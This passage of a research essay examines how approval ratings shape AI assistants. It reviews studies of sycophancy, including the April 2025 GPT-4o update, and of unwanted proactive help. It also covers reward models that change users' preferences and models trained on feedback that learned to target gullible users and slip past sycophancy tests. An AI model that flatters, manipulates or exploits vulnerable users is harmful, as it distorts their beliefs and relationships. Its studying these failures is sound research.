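Visibility seems to matter less than the 2000 study suggested. In *The Paradox of Received Social Support*, Maisel and Gable (2009) followed 67 cohabiting couples and found that visible and invisible support both helped when they were responsive, meaning the recipient felt understood, validated and cared for. In *Positive and negative adjustment in couples undergoing infertility treatment*, people who received more support were less depressed, with no sign of harm. According to a model described in *Impact of COVID-19 on psychological distress in subsequent stages of the pandemic*, the amount and type of help must also match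 the recipient's needs, and accepting it shouldn't make them feel incompetent or indebted.

The larger bar-exam study undermines the helper's own account as evidence. Partners sincerely reported giving support on days that ended badly for the examinee, and the assistant's log of thirty-one attempts is the same kind of report.

Invisible help would also be hard to train with ratings. In *When Visibility Matters* (2013), invisible emotional support didn't make people feel more supported or their discussions more successful, but it did predict whether they achieved their goals later. An assistant that turned down the lights and kept quiet might help its user a lot and still get no rating, because she would have no reason to give one. If its makers found a way to reward invisible help, they would have to watch for cases like the withheld phone calls.

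### Feeling pushed and feeling incompetent

In 1966 the psychologist Jack Brehm coined the term reactance for the urge to resist when we feel someone is restricting our freedom. Anderson and colleagues cite Brehm when they warn that heavy-handed guidance from a chatbot can trigger reactance and make people engage less. In the home, reactance would speed up the loop in which pressure produces refusals, the model classifies the refusals as low mood, and it responds with more pressure.

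Help can also imply that the recipient can't cope, even when she is free to decline it. Semmer, Kälin and colleagues (2025), in *Dysfunctional Social Support*, asked 468 Swiss employees how often people at work helped them in a difficult situation but spoiled the help, for instance by suggesting a solution too early, not really listening, or quickly turning to their own problems. Employees who often received such help reported more strain, even after the researchers controlled for neuroticism, other stresses at work and the amount of good support they received. The effects were not strong, and a survey of this kind can't establish causation. Most of what the home assistant did, though, was suggest solutions too early.

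### Advice that adds to the list

A joke, a playlist and a question all added something to the evening, when the user mainly needed something removed. People who give advice about mental health also tend to suggest adding things. Barry and Adelina (2025), in *People overlook subtractive solutions to mental health problems*, call advice additive if it tells someone to start or do more of something, and subtractive if it tells them to stop or do less. In their first study, 240 Americans read descriptions of people with symptoms of depression or anxiety and wrote recommendations. They gave an average of 2.8 additive suggestions and 0.9 subtractive ones per case. It made no difference whether the person described already had four or eight activities affecting their mental health.

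In Reddit forums about anxiety and depression, the averages were 1.86 additive suggestions and 0.17 subtractive ones. The gap narrowed but remained (3.3 against 2.7) when the researchers explained the distinction, gave participants practice at both kinds of advice, and asked for the subtractive suggestions first.

They then gave similar cases to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model since replaced by newer ones, and collected 800 answers. GPT-4o also favoured advice to add something, and it made more suggestions of this kind than any human participant. When every problem in a case was something harmful the person was doing, such as gambling, people suggested about as many things to drop as to add, but GPT-4o still mostly suggested additions.

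The other exception among the human advisers was advice for a close friend, for whom they suggested roughly equal numbers of additions and subtractions and ranked the subtractions as more beneficial. They may have known what was wearing their friend out. A chatbot knows a new user no better than a stranger would. In the University of Bath's *Why mental health advice often adds to your to-do list* (2025), Adelina proposes that developers make chatbots ask what people might remove from their lives. This could well work, since *Influence of solution efficiency and valence of instruction* reports earlier findings that people subtract more often when the instructions mention subtracting.

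Barry and Adelina are concerned about the total number of suggestions a person receives, because nobody can follow an endless list of good ones and each adviser sees only their own. They didn't test whether advice to add something is worse than advice to give something up. Exercise, for example, may help a depressed person more than giving up any single thing.

### Assistants that speak first

Until recently most chatbots waited for a question. Developers now also build proactive assistants, which decide when to step in. The first studies contain many complaints about timing.

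*Oops, Not Now* (2026) tested an AI helper called PEARL in a game where players put pieces on a track. Four of the ten players objected to its interruptions. One said it gave the answer "before I asked it", and another said it commented on every change before the player had finished making changes. They seldom objected to the content, and several liked the same explanations when they had asked for them. The paper compares PEARL to Clippy, the animated paperclip in Microsoft Office that became notorious for offering unrequested help.

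*Sensing What Surveys Miss* (2026) describes an earlier two-week study of 18 users, who accepted identical suggestions three times as often at moments they considered appropriate. The result is slightly circular, since people may call a moment appropriate because they felt like accepting help, but it shows that the same words can be welcome or unwelcome within a single day. Writers in *Designing Proactive Thought Partners for Writing* (2026) judged timing by whether a suggestion fitted what they were trying to do, which software can't easily infer from a pause in typing. They minded suggestions less when they appeared at the side of the screen and faded away.

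In *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI* (2026), a five-day field study, a programming assistant did something close to step 4 of the loop. When developers declined an edit, it sometimes made another suggestion. They generally rejected this one too, although some liked it when the assistant opened a chat with the relevant code already in it.

Asking before helping may not make help much more welcome. In *Proactive AI Adoption can be Threatening*, Harari and Amir (2025) had 761 American workers imagine preparing a client presentation. In some versions the workers asked ChatGPT or a colleague for help, and in others the helper offered it unprompted. The workers then rated statements such as "This helper makes me question my competence". Unrequested help from ChatGPT raised the average threat score from 2.37 to 2.70, about a quarter of a standard deviation. Unrequested help from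 a colleague raised it from 1.83 to 2.83.

A second experiment, with 571 workers, separated offering help from simply giving it:

| What the AI did | Threat to the worker's sense of competence | Willingness to accept its help |
|---|---|---|
| Helped after the worker asked | 2.47 | 5.38 |
| Offered, and asked whether to proceed | 2.93 | 4.88 |
| Made a draft without asking | 2.84 | 5.08 |

The offer was no less threatening than the finished draft. These workers reported what they would do in an imagined situation where others would judge their competence, so the experiments don't establish how people treat a real assistant over months. Still, participants in *ProAgent* (2025), who tried a proactive assistant in daily life, had a similar complaint. They often saw generic questions about whether they needed help as unnecessary interruptions, and preferred something concrete, such as when the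 next bus would arrive.

Some people tolerate or even welcome interruptions from an assistant. Three of the 20 participants in *Pro²Assist* (2026), which guides people through practical tasks step by step, noticed mistimed interruptions but found them acceptable because they were mostly reminders that came a little early. In *ProactiveVA* (2025), which tests an agent that helps people explore data, participants carried out an average of 8.5 of the agent's 13.5 suggestions. Six of them shortened a time setting for the agent from three seconds to one. One later changed it back because they had found a clearer strategy and wanted less intervention.

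These are mostly small studies of people at work or play, and none involves a grieving user. They suggest that no fixed level of initiative will suit everyone, or even suit one person all afternoon. Harari and Amir recommend letting people choose how much initiative a system takes, and making it easy to postpone or mute. A mute button would have ended the loop after the first joke, as long as the software didn't treat pressing it as a sign of low mood.

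### When unwelcome help does good

People often resent help that benefits them. A physiotherapist makes patients do exercises they dislike, and a good friend may insist on a walk. Anderson and colleagues argue that we trust mentors and therapists partly because they are willing to tell us what we don't want to hear. An assistant that never did anything unwelcome would be useless for some of the problems people most need help with.

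Some evidence suggests that people underrate unpleasant support. *An Experimental Study on the Effectiveness of Disclosing Stressful Life Events* cites research on public speaking in which speakers who talked about their feelings felt less fear but didn't rate the conversation as more supportive. A rating taken right after the help can therefore be too low as well as too high.

This reply is correct, but it doesn't justify what the home assistant does, because any meddler can claim that people will be grateful one day. Unlike the assistant, the physiotherapist has evidence of the patient's need, such as a stiff knee, that doesn't come from the patient's reluctance. In the loop, the assistant treated the refusals themselves as evidence of need. The physiotherapist also checks whether the knee bends further after a month, while the assistant checks only whether the person smiles.

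Consent matters too. The patient chose to come to the clinic and can leave. Our user might tell her assistant in January, "Make me ring my sister on Sundays, even if I grumble." She would not welcome a reminder in March, but she would have asked for it. Anderson and colleagues want users to choose such a role for the system, to hear a brief reason when it pushes back, and to be able to overrule it.

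The difficult cases are those in which a person's condition makes her refuse the help she needs. Someone with severe depression may turn everyone away, and an assistant that always gave up at the first "not now" would leave her without help. The case for persisting depends on how much harm is likely and whether it could be undone. The woman in our example was silent for one evening after her father's funeral, which gives her assistant no good reason to persist. If she had barely eaten or spoken for two weeks, it would have good reason to tell her it was worried and suggest calling her sister or a doctor, even if she had told it to be quiet.

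## Approval in the moment and benefit afterwards

Some people complain about unwelcome help, but when they enjoy an answer that does them no good, they have no reason to complain and may well rate it highly. Suppose a month after the funeral, our user quarrels with her sister about their father's house and hangs up on her. She asks the assistant whether she was right. It tells her that she deserves better and that her sister is being greedy. She feels relieved and taps the thumbs-up button.

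The company now has a record of a satisfied user. But whether the answer helped her depends on facts that aren't in the record, such as whether her sister really was greedy and whether the two are speaking again by Christmas.

The proxy that chatbot developers use most is approval, meaning any sign that a person likes an answer when she receives it. People give it for free while they use the product, and it is usually sincere. Since 2025, several large studies have examined how well it predicts later benefit.

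### Where the ratings go

Ratings can influence a chatbot during training, when the company decides whether to release it, and once people are using it. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes all three for GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time.

During reinforcement learning, several reward signals score each answer. They cover such things as whether the answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the company's specification, and whether users like it. The behaviour that results depends on how much weight each signal has. In the simplest case, the total reward is a weighted average of two signals. Here are invented scores for two answers to the question about the sister:

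| Answer | Main signal | Users' approval | Total if approval counts for 10% | Total if it counts for 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "You were right to hang up" | 4 | 9 | 4.5 | 6.0 |
| "You were upset, but hear her out" | 6 | 5 | 5.9 | 5.6 |

The flattering answer scores higher once approval makes up more than a third of the total. This can happen even when both signals are accurate, because users do prefer the flattering answer and the developer has only changed how much their preference counts.

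Before a release, OpenAI runs the new model on sets of test questions, and experienced staff talk to it to see how it behaves. A small number of users then try it in an A/B test, which compares two versions of a product on different groups of people. The company looks at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, their choices between answers shown side by side, and their patterns of use. Approval can therefore help both to train a model and to decide whether the training worked.

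### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The update combined several changes that OpenAI hoped would make better use of user feedback, the model's memory of its users, and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes the clicks probably increased sycophancy further, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

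Before release, the model generally did well on the test questions, including those about behaviour, and users in the A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off, though they worried more about its tone and style than about sycophancy. None of the release tests measured sycophancy, even though OpenAI's specification explicitly discourages it and staff had been discussing the risk for a while. OpenAI gave the users' approval more weight than the testers' unease and released the model.

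By Sunday 27 April the company realised this had been a mistake. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, a process that took about 24 hours.

The A/B test was a poor check because it relied on the same kind of signal that the update had made more important in training. A model that has learned to please people will also please the people in the test. The testers noticed something because they applied a different standard. OpenAI has since promised to test for sycophancy before each release, and to hold back a model that behaves badly even if its A/B results are good.

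We can learn less from the episode about which change did the damage. OpenAI altered several things at once, calls its diagnosis an early assessment, and gives no measurements to support it. Its first explanation, which *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) reproduces, was that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

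### How often chatbots take the user's side

The April update was an extreme case of something common. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other developers for social sycophancy, their term for excessively affirming a user's actions, perspective or self-image. Earlier research had mostly checked whether a chatbot would agree with a false statement, such as that Nice is the capital of France. A chatbot can be socially sycophantic even while contradicting the user, since someone who writes "I think I did something wrong" may be hoping to hear that she did what was right for her.

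Their measure is the action endorsement rate:

endorsement rate = (replies that endorse the user's action) / (replies that endorse it + replies that reject it)

They applied it to three sets of messages. The first held 3,027 requests for personal advice. The second held 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and others vote on whether the writer was in the wrong. The forum had blamed the writer in every case. The third held 6,560 statements about problematic actions, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto some work. In one example cited by The Decoder, someone asks whether it was all right to hang their rubbish on a tree in a park that had no bins. The top answer on Reddit was that visitors to parks without bins are expected to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o replied that the writer's intention to clean up was "commendable" and that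 the lack of bins was unfortunate.

On average, the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. This seems to mean percentage points, since the figures for the three sets are 48, 51 and 47, and a ratio can't be calculated for the forum posts, where people endorsed none of the actions. If so, the models endorsed about 87% of the actions in ordinary requests for advice, and people endorsed 39%.

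The forum result is weaker evidence of flattery than it looks. In a preprint with the same title, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) explain that the models had to answer these posts with only a verdict. Random verdicts would have cleared about half of the writers, and the models cleared 51%. The models often disagreed with the forum, but this alone doesn't show that they were flattering anyone. The advice requests are better evidence, because people had answered the same questions and were much less favourable. However, the rate for these requests leaves out replies that took no explicit side. For a typical model, only 885 of the 3,027 replies counted, although the pattern held when the researchers classified the rest in other ways. The human answers came from newspaper-style columnists and popular Reddit comments, and both may be blunter than a friend.

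Cheng and colleagues tested these models between March and August 2025, and newer ones seem less sycophantic. Willison (2026) quotes results from Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance*, which used an automatic classifier to check whether Claude pushed back, held its position when challenged, praised ideas only as much as they deserved, and spoke frankly. The classifier found sycophancy in 9% of conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% about spirituality. The 9% and the 51% come from different tests, so the gap between them doesn't measure progress. Comparing models on the same test is better, and Anthropic reports that sycophancy is "markedly improved" in Claude Sonnet 5 compared with Sonnet 4.6.

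The same assessment found slightly more "wet blanket" replies, which are too discouraging, dismissive or moralising. A sycophancy score is also a proxy, and developers can over-optimise it. For example, a model that blamed every writer would get a perfect score on the 2,000 forum posts.

### Preferring the answer that makes you surer

Frequent agreement would matter less if people discounted it. Cheng and colleagues ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans to find out whether they do. (The preprint reported two of them, with 1,604 people.) In two, participants imagined being the person the Reddit forum had blamed for a conflict, then read a reply that either supported or criticised that person. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with GPT-4o for eight rounds. The researchers had instructed the model either to take the participant's side or to oppose it.

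The table gives the estimated effect of the sycophantic replies, compared with the critical ones, on seven-point scales.

| | Imagined conflict, tone varied (804 people) | Imagined conflict, claimed source varied (801) | Real conflict, live chat (800) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
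| Likelihood of coming back | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

The effects also appeared in people's messages to the other person in the conflict. Of those who had received criticism, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received support.

Participants who were told that a human had written the reply trusted the source more and rated the advice more highly, but they were swayed no more than those told it came from an AI. A warm, chatty tone made no difference to how far people were swayed either. Participants often described the sycophantic model as "objective" or "fair". In an exploratory analysis, its replies were less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view, which may be how it made people less willing to apologise.

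The main difficulty is that the experiments compared flattery only with opposition. In the live chats, the researchers told the opposing model to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", whatever they were. They included no neutral condition because they found that people often took a neutral reply as mild support. The results therefore measure the difference between the effects of flattery and scolding. We can't tell how much of that difference comes from flattery making people too sure of themselves and how much from scolding making them doubt themselves.

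There was at least a consensus that the person was in the wrong in the imagined conflicts, but nobody had established who was in the wrong in the real ones, so some participants who felt surer after the chat may have been right. Participants answered the questionnaires straight after the conversation, so they could only report what they intended to do. We don't know whether they apologised the following week, or whether that made anyone happier.

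The ratings are more encouraging than Cheng and colleagues suggest. People rated a chatbot that condemned them only about half a point lower than one that took their side, so they were far from rewarding agreement alone. But if raters lean even slightly towards agreement across thousands of comparisons, a reward model can learn the tendency and reinforcement learning can amplify it.

### Ratings before and after people act

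Experiments with strangers can't show what people approve of when they talk to a chatbot about their own lives. Sharma and colleagues studied this in 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Claude models, rather than the researchers, read and classified the conversations. On a validation set, over 95% of the models' ratings were within one severity level of a human's.

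They looked for conversations that could distort a person's beliefs, values or actions:

- **Reality distortion** leaves someone with false beliefs. The assistant might confirm that the sister has been plotting for years to get the house.
- **Value judgement distortion** replaces a person's own sense of right and wrong. Our user might ask whether she is a bad daughter and adopt whatever answer she gets.
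- **Action distortion** leads her to do things that don't reflect her values, for example if she sends her sister a harsh message that the assistant wrote.

Since a transcript rarely reveals someone's values, the researchers mostly measured the potential for distortion. In its summary of the study, Anthropic reports severe potential for distortion of reality in about 1 in 1,300 conversations, of value judgements in 1 in 2,100 and of actions in 1 in 6,000. Mild potential was much more common, appearing in 1 in 50 to 1 in 70 conversations. Moderate or severe potential of some kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in fewer than 1% of those about software. If Claude's rate applied to a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day, around 76,000 of them would have severe potential for reality distortion.

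To see what users thought of such conversations, Sharma and colleagues examined a separate set of more than 500,000 that people had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. About 80% of all ratings were positive. For each of the three kinds of distortion, the share was higher among conversations with moderate or severe potential for it.

The pattern changed when the conversation contained signs that the distortion had actually happened. Approval fell well below average where people had acted against their values or adopted judgements that weren't their own. Some had sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted, and came back to say things like "it wasn't me" or "I should have listened to my own intuition". Approval stayed above average where people had come to believe something false. Several had ended relationships or sent confrontational messages because of those beliefs, and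 most still held them.

The fall in ratings is partly a result of the method, because the researchers identified these cases partly by looking for expressions of regret, and people who regret following advice will rate it badly. The result for false beliefs is more informative. A person who has accepted a false account of her sister has no reason to rate the assistant badly, and if believing it ends the relationship, she may blame her sister for that too.

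The ratings come from people who chose to press a button, and they may differ from other users. Each rating covers a whole conversation, and we don't know how the same person would have rated a more cautious reply. As Sharma and colleagues accept, people may also have good reasons to hand over a decision. The high ratings are therefore compatible with many of these conversations having been harmless or useful.

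The share of positive ratings rose from 75.7% in October 2024 to 83.7% a year later. Over the same period, moderate or severe potential for distortion became more common among the rated conversations. One increase did not necessarily cause the other, since the models also became more capable and the mix of users and topics changed. But a company that watched only the ratings would have seen an improvement and missed the growing potential for distortion.

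### What a reward model makes of it

A good reward model might correct for the weaknesses of raw clicks. Sharma and colleagues tested one that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They had Claude invent 3,600 conversations in which a user invites a distorting reply, for instance by asking to have a suspicion confirmed, and kept the 360 most likely to produce one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then wrote 32 replies to each. The researchers used best-of-*n* sampling to test the effect of selecting more strongly for high scores.

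People's clicks seemed to reveal a preference for distorting replies. The reward model neither favoured nor avoided these replies, so their share hardly changed. Where the 32 replies included a non-distorting one, a selector that always chose such a reply would have removed most of the problem.

One published example shows how hard it is to say which reply is better. A user with a report due at five hasn't eaten, is tired, and asks the assistant to "just decide for me". One reply orders the user to stop and eat, then work for 45 minutes. The other also suggests eating first, but adds that the user knows the situation best and asks what sounds doable. The reward model scored the first reply 0.838 and the second −0.139. If these scores work like those in the reward-model formula, they correspond to a predicted chance of about 73% that a person would choose the first.

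The researchers count the first reply as distorting. I think many people in that state would be better off with it, since it is good advice about lunch and they have asked someone else to decide. It would be much more worrying for the chatbot to decide if the user had asked whether to leave a marriage. Sharma and colleagues also found that the model they used to classify the replies was inconsistent, and sometimes classified the same advice differently depending on whether it included a phrase like "you know best". A developer who used that classifier to train a chatbot might mostly teach it to add the phrase.

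### Following advice and feeling better

Acting on advice is a stronger endorsement than clicking a button. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) measured how often people act on AI advice and whether they benefit. The team, mostly at the UK AI Security Institute, recruited 2,302 British adults, broadly representative of the population, to talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. The researchers randomly assigned about one in nine to a control group, which discussed a hobby or interest. The rest discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, whichever they chose. About 95% of participants answered further questions two to three weeks later.

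By then, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the chatbot's advice. GPT-4o also gives advice about hobbies, and 59.5% of the hobby group said they had followed it. People were about as likely to follow advice with serious consequences as advice with trivial ones. Giving the model personal details about the user raised the rate from 73.6% to 77.7%.

People who discussed a problem ended up no better off than people who talked about hobbies. The two groups gave similar answers when asked whether the advice had made them feel better. On a wellbeing score that combined ten questionnaires, the group that discussed a problem scored slightly lower than the hobby group straight after the chat, by 0.09. At the follow-up the gap was 0.02, which is indistinguishable from zero.

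The early dip is relative to people whose mood had just risen because they had talked about something they enjoy. A twenty-minute conversation about a troubled marriage may be less cheerful than one about gardening and still be worth having. A system that maximised mood at the end of each chat would learn to steer people away from difficult subjects, even when talking about them would help.

Every participant talked to a chatbot, so the trial can't show whether both kinds of conversation helped a little or neither did. Wellbeing returned roughly to where it had started in both groups, which makes a large lasting benefit unlikely. People who followed the advice reported greater improvements than those who didn't, but this was just as true of advice about hobbies. They may simply have been more motivated to change something in their lives.

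A general wellbeing score could also miss some benefits. If the chatbot persuaded someone to have a mole checked, the gain might not appear for years. The participants reported their own behaviour, had only one conversation, and mostly brought fairly minor problems. A filter also replaced any reply that looked harmful. The study is therefore weak evidence about people who confide in a chatbot every night. A four-week trial of relationship-seeking AI is closer to that kind of use.

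In the trial by Luettgau and colleagues, people acted on a chatbot's advice, but their wellbeing was no better for it than if they had talked about a hobby. The trial didn't set out to compare flattering advice with frank advice. Its overall measure of sycophancy didn't predict whether people followed the advice, although flattery did in an exploratory analysis.

### What approval is good for

Despite these results, developers should not ignore approval. OpenAI points out that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. I would trust a thumbs-down more than a thumbs-up, because a person who likes an answer may have missed a fault in it. User feedback also helped with the April update. The small test before release had misled OpenAI, but two days of wider use, including what users said, were enough to show that it had to withdraw the model.

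The alternative to asking users is to let somebody else decide what is good for them, and other judges also make mistakes. OpenAI's expert testers sensed a problem but didn't identify it as sycophancy. Reddit voters hear one side of a quarrel and may enjoy condemning strangers. A developer who treats every satisfied user as a victim of flattery will end up with a chatbot that lectures people. People sometimes need comfort, and agreement is sycophantic only if it is unjustified. If our user sat with her father every day for his last month, an assistant that tells her she did her best is giving her an accurate answer that she also likes.

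Approval is most useful when people can check an answer soon after they get it. A programmer who runs the code knows within a minute whether it works, and a thumbs-up after that reflects whether it did. Answers about other people are harder to check. Our user can't check what her sister was thinking, and the assistant has heard only the user's account of the call. Even an honest assistant could easily side with her for that reason alone. It could first ask her what her sister would say about the house, though she might rate that reply lower than one that took her side.

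The regretful messages in the Claude conversations suggest that people consider consequences in their ratings once they know about them. This is a reason to collect feedback later, which Sharma and colleagues recommend exploring. Later feedback would help with the harsh message to the sister, which our user might regret within a day. It would help less with a false belief that her sister had been plotting against her, because the user might still be grateful to the assistant a year later.

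## When the system changes what the person wants

If a system has changed what a person wants, she can stay grateful to it without believing anything false. Suppose our user spends most winter evenings talking to her assistant, which is patient and never busy. By spring she would rather talk to it than to her friends. She sincerely rates it highly, but she is judging it by a preference it helped create.

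This is the possibility Hibbard conceded in 2012, that a system rewarded for satisfying people may make them easier to satisfy.

### Earlier, present or later preferences

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, set out the problem formally. In the usual model of reinforcement learning, one fixed reward function scores every step. Their model adds a variable θ for the person's cognitive state, which covers everything that affects how she evaluates things, including her preferences, beliefs and emotions. An action *a* in situation *s* now earns *R*(*s*, *a*; θ), and it can change θ as well as *s*. The system could then maximise any of three totals:

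- earlier preferences: the sum of *R*(*s*, *a*; θ at the start) over all steps
- preferences at the time: the sum of *R*(*s*, *a*; θ at that step)
- later preferences: the sum of *R*(*s*, *a*; θ at the end)

A two-month example with our user shows how these can disagree. By her present preferences, a month of evenings with friends is worth 6 and a month with the assistant is worth 2. If she came to prefer the assistant, a month with friends would be worth 2 and a month with the assistant 9. The assistant can choose from three plans. It can leave her evenings alone, and her preferences stay the same. It can leave her evenings alone for the first month but belittle her friends at breakfast, so that she spends the second month at home with the assistant and prefers being there. Or it can take up every evening from the start, and her preferences change at the end of the first month.

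| Plan | By her earlier preferences | By her preferences at the time | By her later preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave her evenings alone | 6 + 6 = **12** | 6 + 6 = 12 | 6 + 6 = 12 |
| Belittle her friends at breakfast | 6 + 2 = 8 | 6 + 9 = **15** | 2 + 9 = 11 |
| Take every evening | 2 + 2 = 4 | 2 + 9 = 11 | 9 + 9 = **18** |

Each column recommends a different plan. Learning more about her preferences wouldn't help us choose between them, because the example assumes the system already knows them all. The numbers aren't enough either. If the friends were drinking companions and the new preference was for evenings at a choir, the table would be the same, but many people would want her preferences to change. Carroll and colleagues make the same point by retelling one of their own examples with a different story.

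Developers choose whether a system serves people's earlier, current or later preferences, even if they don't mean to. A recommender system trained on clicks uses the preferences people have when they click. RLHF is closer to using later preferences, since people rate an answer after it has affected them. A developer who learns someone's preferences once and then trains a system to satisfy them over a long period uses the earlier ones.

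A system scored by the preferences a person holds at each moment is rewarded for changing those preferences if higher ratings soon outweigh any initial loss. In one of Carroll and colleagues' examples, Bob dislikes conspiracy theories. He rates the first one he sees at −100, but it turns him into a believer who rates later ones at +100. The system's total is zero after two steps and positive from the third. They also prove a more general result for cases where preferences can change only once and irreversibly. If the person's average rating after the change can be higher than any average available without it, a system that plans far enough ahead will cause the change.

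A system that looked only one step ahead would not try to change what Bob wants, but it would have other faults. For example, it would have no reason to avoid clickbait, which pleases people briefly but makes them trust later recommendations less.

Relying on earlier preferences can lock people into them. If Bob is a believer when the developers record his preferences, the system will keep him a believer and convert him back if he changes his mind. Relying on earlier preferences can also make someone miserable. In an example adapted from Parfit, Derek longs to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. A system that follows his original ambition makes him a poet and keeps him a poet.

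Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives. Each one either can lead to influence that seems objectionable or is so cautious that following it often means doing nothing.

### Is someone who is easier to please better off?

Philosophers and economists argued about this long before chatbots. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), Jon Elster discussed the fable of the fox that decides the grapes it can't reach are sour. He called this an adaptive preference, a want that adjusts to the available options without the person noticing. He contrasted it with deliberately training oneself to want less, as the Stoics advised.

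The economist Amartya Sen argued that measuring wellbeing by asking people can miss deprivation. In 1944, the year after the Bengal famine, a survey near Calcutta asked widows and widowers about their health. Almost half the widowers said they were ill or in indifferent health, but only about one widow in forty did, although women there were generally more deprived. In *Women and Human Development* (2000), Martha Nussbaum described malnourished women in southern India who didn't think their living conditions were unhealthy until a government programme taught them otherwise. Both concluded that we should judge how people's lives are going partly by what they are able to do and be.

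A hedonist can reply that a hungry woman who is content feels better than an equally hungry woman who is angry about it. Adaptation is also often sensible. We don't pity a fifty-year-old who has stopped wanting to play professional football. Donald Bruckner argued in "In Defense of Adaptive Preferences" (2009) that many adaptive preferences are fully rational, and that the ones worth pursuing are those the person endorses. It is also somewhat insulting to tell contented people that they are wrong about their own lives.

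But contentment doesn't make a malnourished person any healthier, and an objective list theorist counts their poor health as a loss. Desire theorists are divided. Our user gets what she wants in the spring, but those who count only informed desires would ask whether she would still want it if she knew how she came to want it.

The defence of adaptation works less well for our user than for the fox. The fox can't have the grapes, so disliking them spares it some frustration. Our user's friends live nearby, so her new preference makes her miss time with them she could have had, without sparing her any frustration, while the assistant's score goes up. She may not even become easier to please, since she could come to crave the assistant's company without enjoying it much, like the people on Parfit's drug.

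I think a person whose wants have adapted is better off if the adaptation spares her distress over something she can't change. She is probably worse off if it leads her to give up something good she could have kept.

### Models that learned whom to please

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) is an early demonstration of what training on users' ratings might do. The researchers trained a small language model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. Some of these users rewarded the chatbot for encouraging harmful habits, and it learned to do so within a few rounds. When only 2% of users gave such ratings, it learned to recognise them from cues in the conversation, such as signs that they were gullible or dependent, and behaved properly with almost everyone else. Tests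 for sycophancy and toxicity often found nothing unusual. Using another model to filter the training data helped in some settings, but in others the chatbot learned subtler manipulation.

The researchers designed the susceptible users to reward bad advice, so the experiment can't show how common such users are. The chatbot mostly found people whose existing wants made them easy to please, rather than changing what people wanted. In one setting, though, it pushed undecided users towards a harmful choice, because the simulation had them enjoy the choice and give better ratings afterwards.

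Later work with real users found the same kind of incentive but milder behaviour. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) trained a chatbot on users' "love" reactions. The paper reports that people tended to send these when a conversation was ending, so the chatbot learned to say "bye". The share of its messages containing the word rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, and it sometimes ended conversations for no reason. In the ratings that Sharma and colleagues analysed, potentially distorting conversations did better than average, which suggests that real feedback can also reward worse behaviour.

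Newer models can single out vulnerable people when told to sell something. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, gave 15 models the role of a company's chat assistant, with hidden instructions to steer customers towards an option the model would not otherwise recommend. Twelve of them used a customer's distress or shortage of money as a reason to take that option. Among the nine open-source models, the instruction increased such replies by 6.7 percentage points more for anxious customers than for calm ones, and by 10.4 points more for customers short of money than for those with plenty. OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol hardly ever promoted the option. These models were following instructions, so the study doesn't show that they had learned from ratings to target people.

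### Liking less and wanting more

Psychologists distinguish liking, the pleasure an experience gives, from wanting, the drive to seek it again. The two usually rise and fall together, but an addict may crave a drug she no longer enjoys.

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) tested over four weeks whether a warm chatbot can separate liking from wanting. They trained a steering vector, a list of numbers that makes a model warmer when added to its internal activations and colder when subtracted. Applying it to the language model Llama-3.1-70B at five strengths (−1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1) produced versions ranging from one that was cold and formal to one that joked, expressed emotion and claimed to have had its own experiences. Participants could easily have talked a model out of a written instruction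 to be cold, but the vector's effect was much harder to override.

The researchers recruited 2,028 British adults, of whom 1,996 had at least one conversation. Each talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday. The researchers also randomly assigned them to discuss either personal matters or British politics, and to use a model with or without memory of earlier conversations. The table compares the two warm versions with the two cold ones.

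| Outcome | Difference between warm and cold versions |
|---|---|
| How engaging, first session (0 to 100) | +11 |
| How engaging, twentieth session (0 to 100) | +4 |
| How helpful, averaged over the month (0 to 100) | +0.2, not distinguishable from zero |
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over (0 to 100) | +6.0 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future (0 to 100) | +5.8 |
| Emotional health after four weeks (standard deviations) | 0.00 |
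| Social health after four weeks (standard deviations) | +0.04, not distinguishable from zero |

The gap in engagement narrowed because people tired of the warm versions and came to like the cold ones more. Sadness at the end of each week's conversations (separation distress) rose in every group, but faster with the warm versions. People felt less understood as the month went on, especially with the warm versions. The warm versions also improved people's mood slightly more after each conversation, but that benefit faded too. A developer who compared the versions in a single session, as companies usually do when they collect ratings, would have overestimated the long-run appeal of warmth almost threefold.

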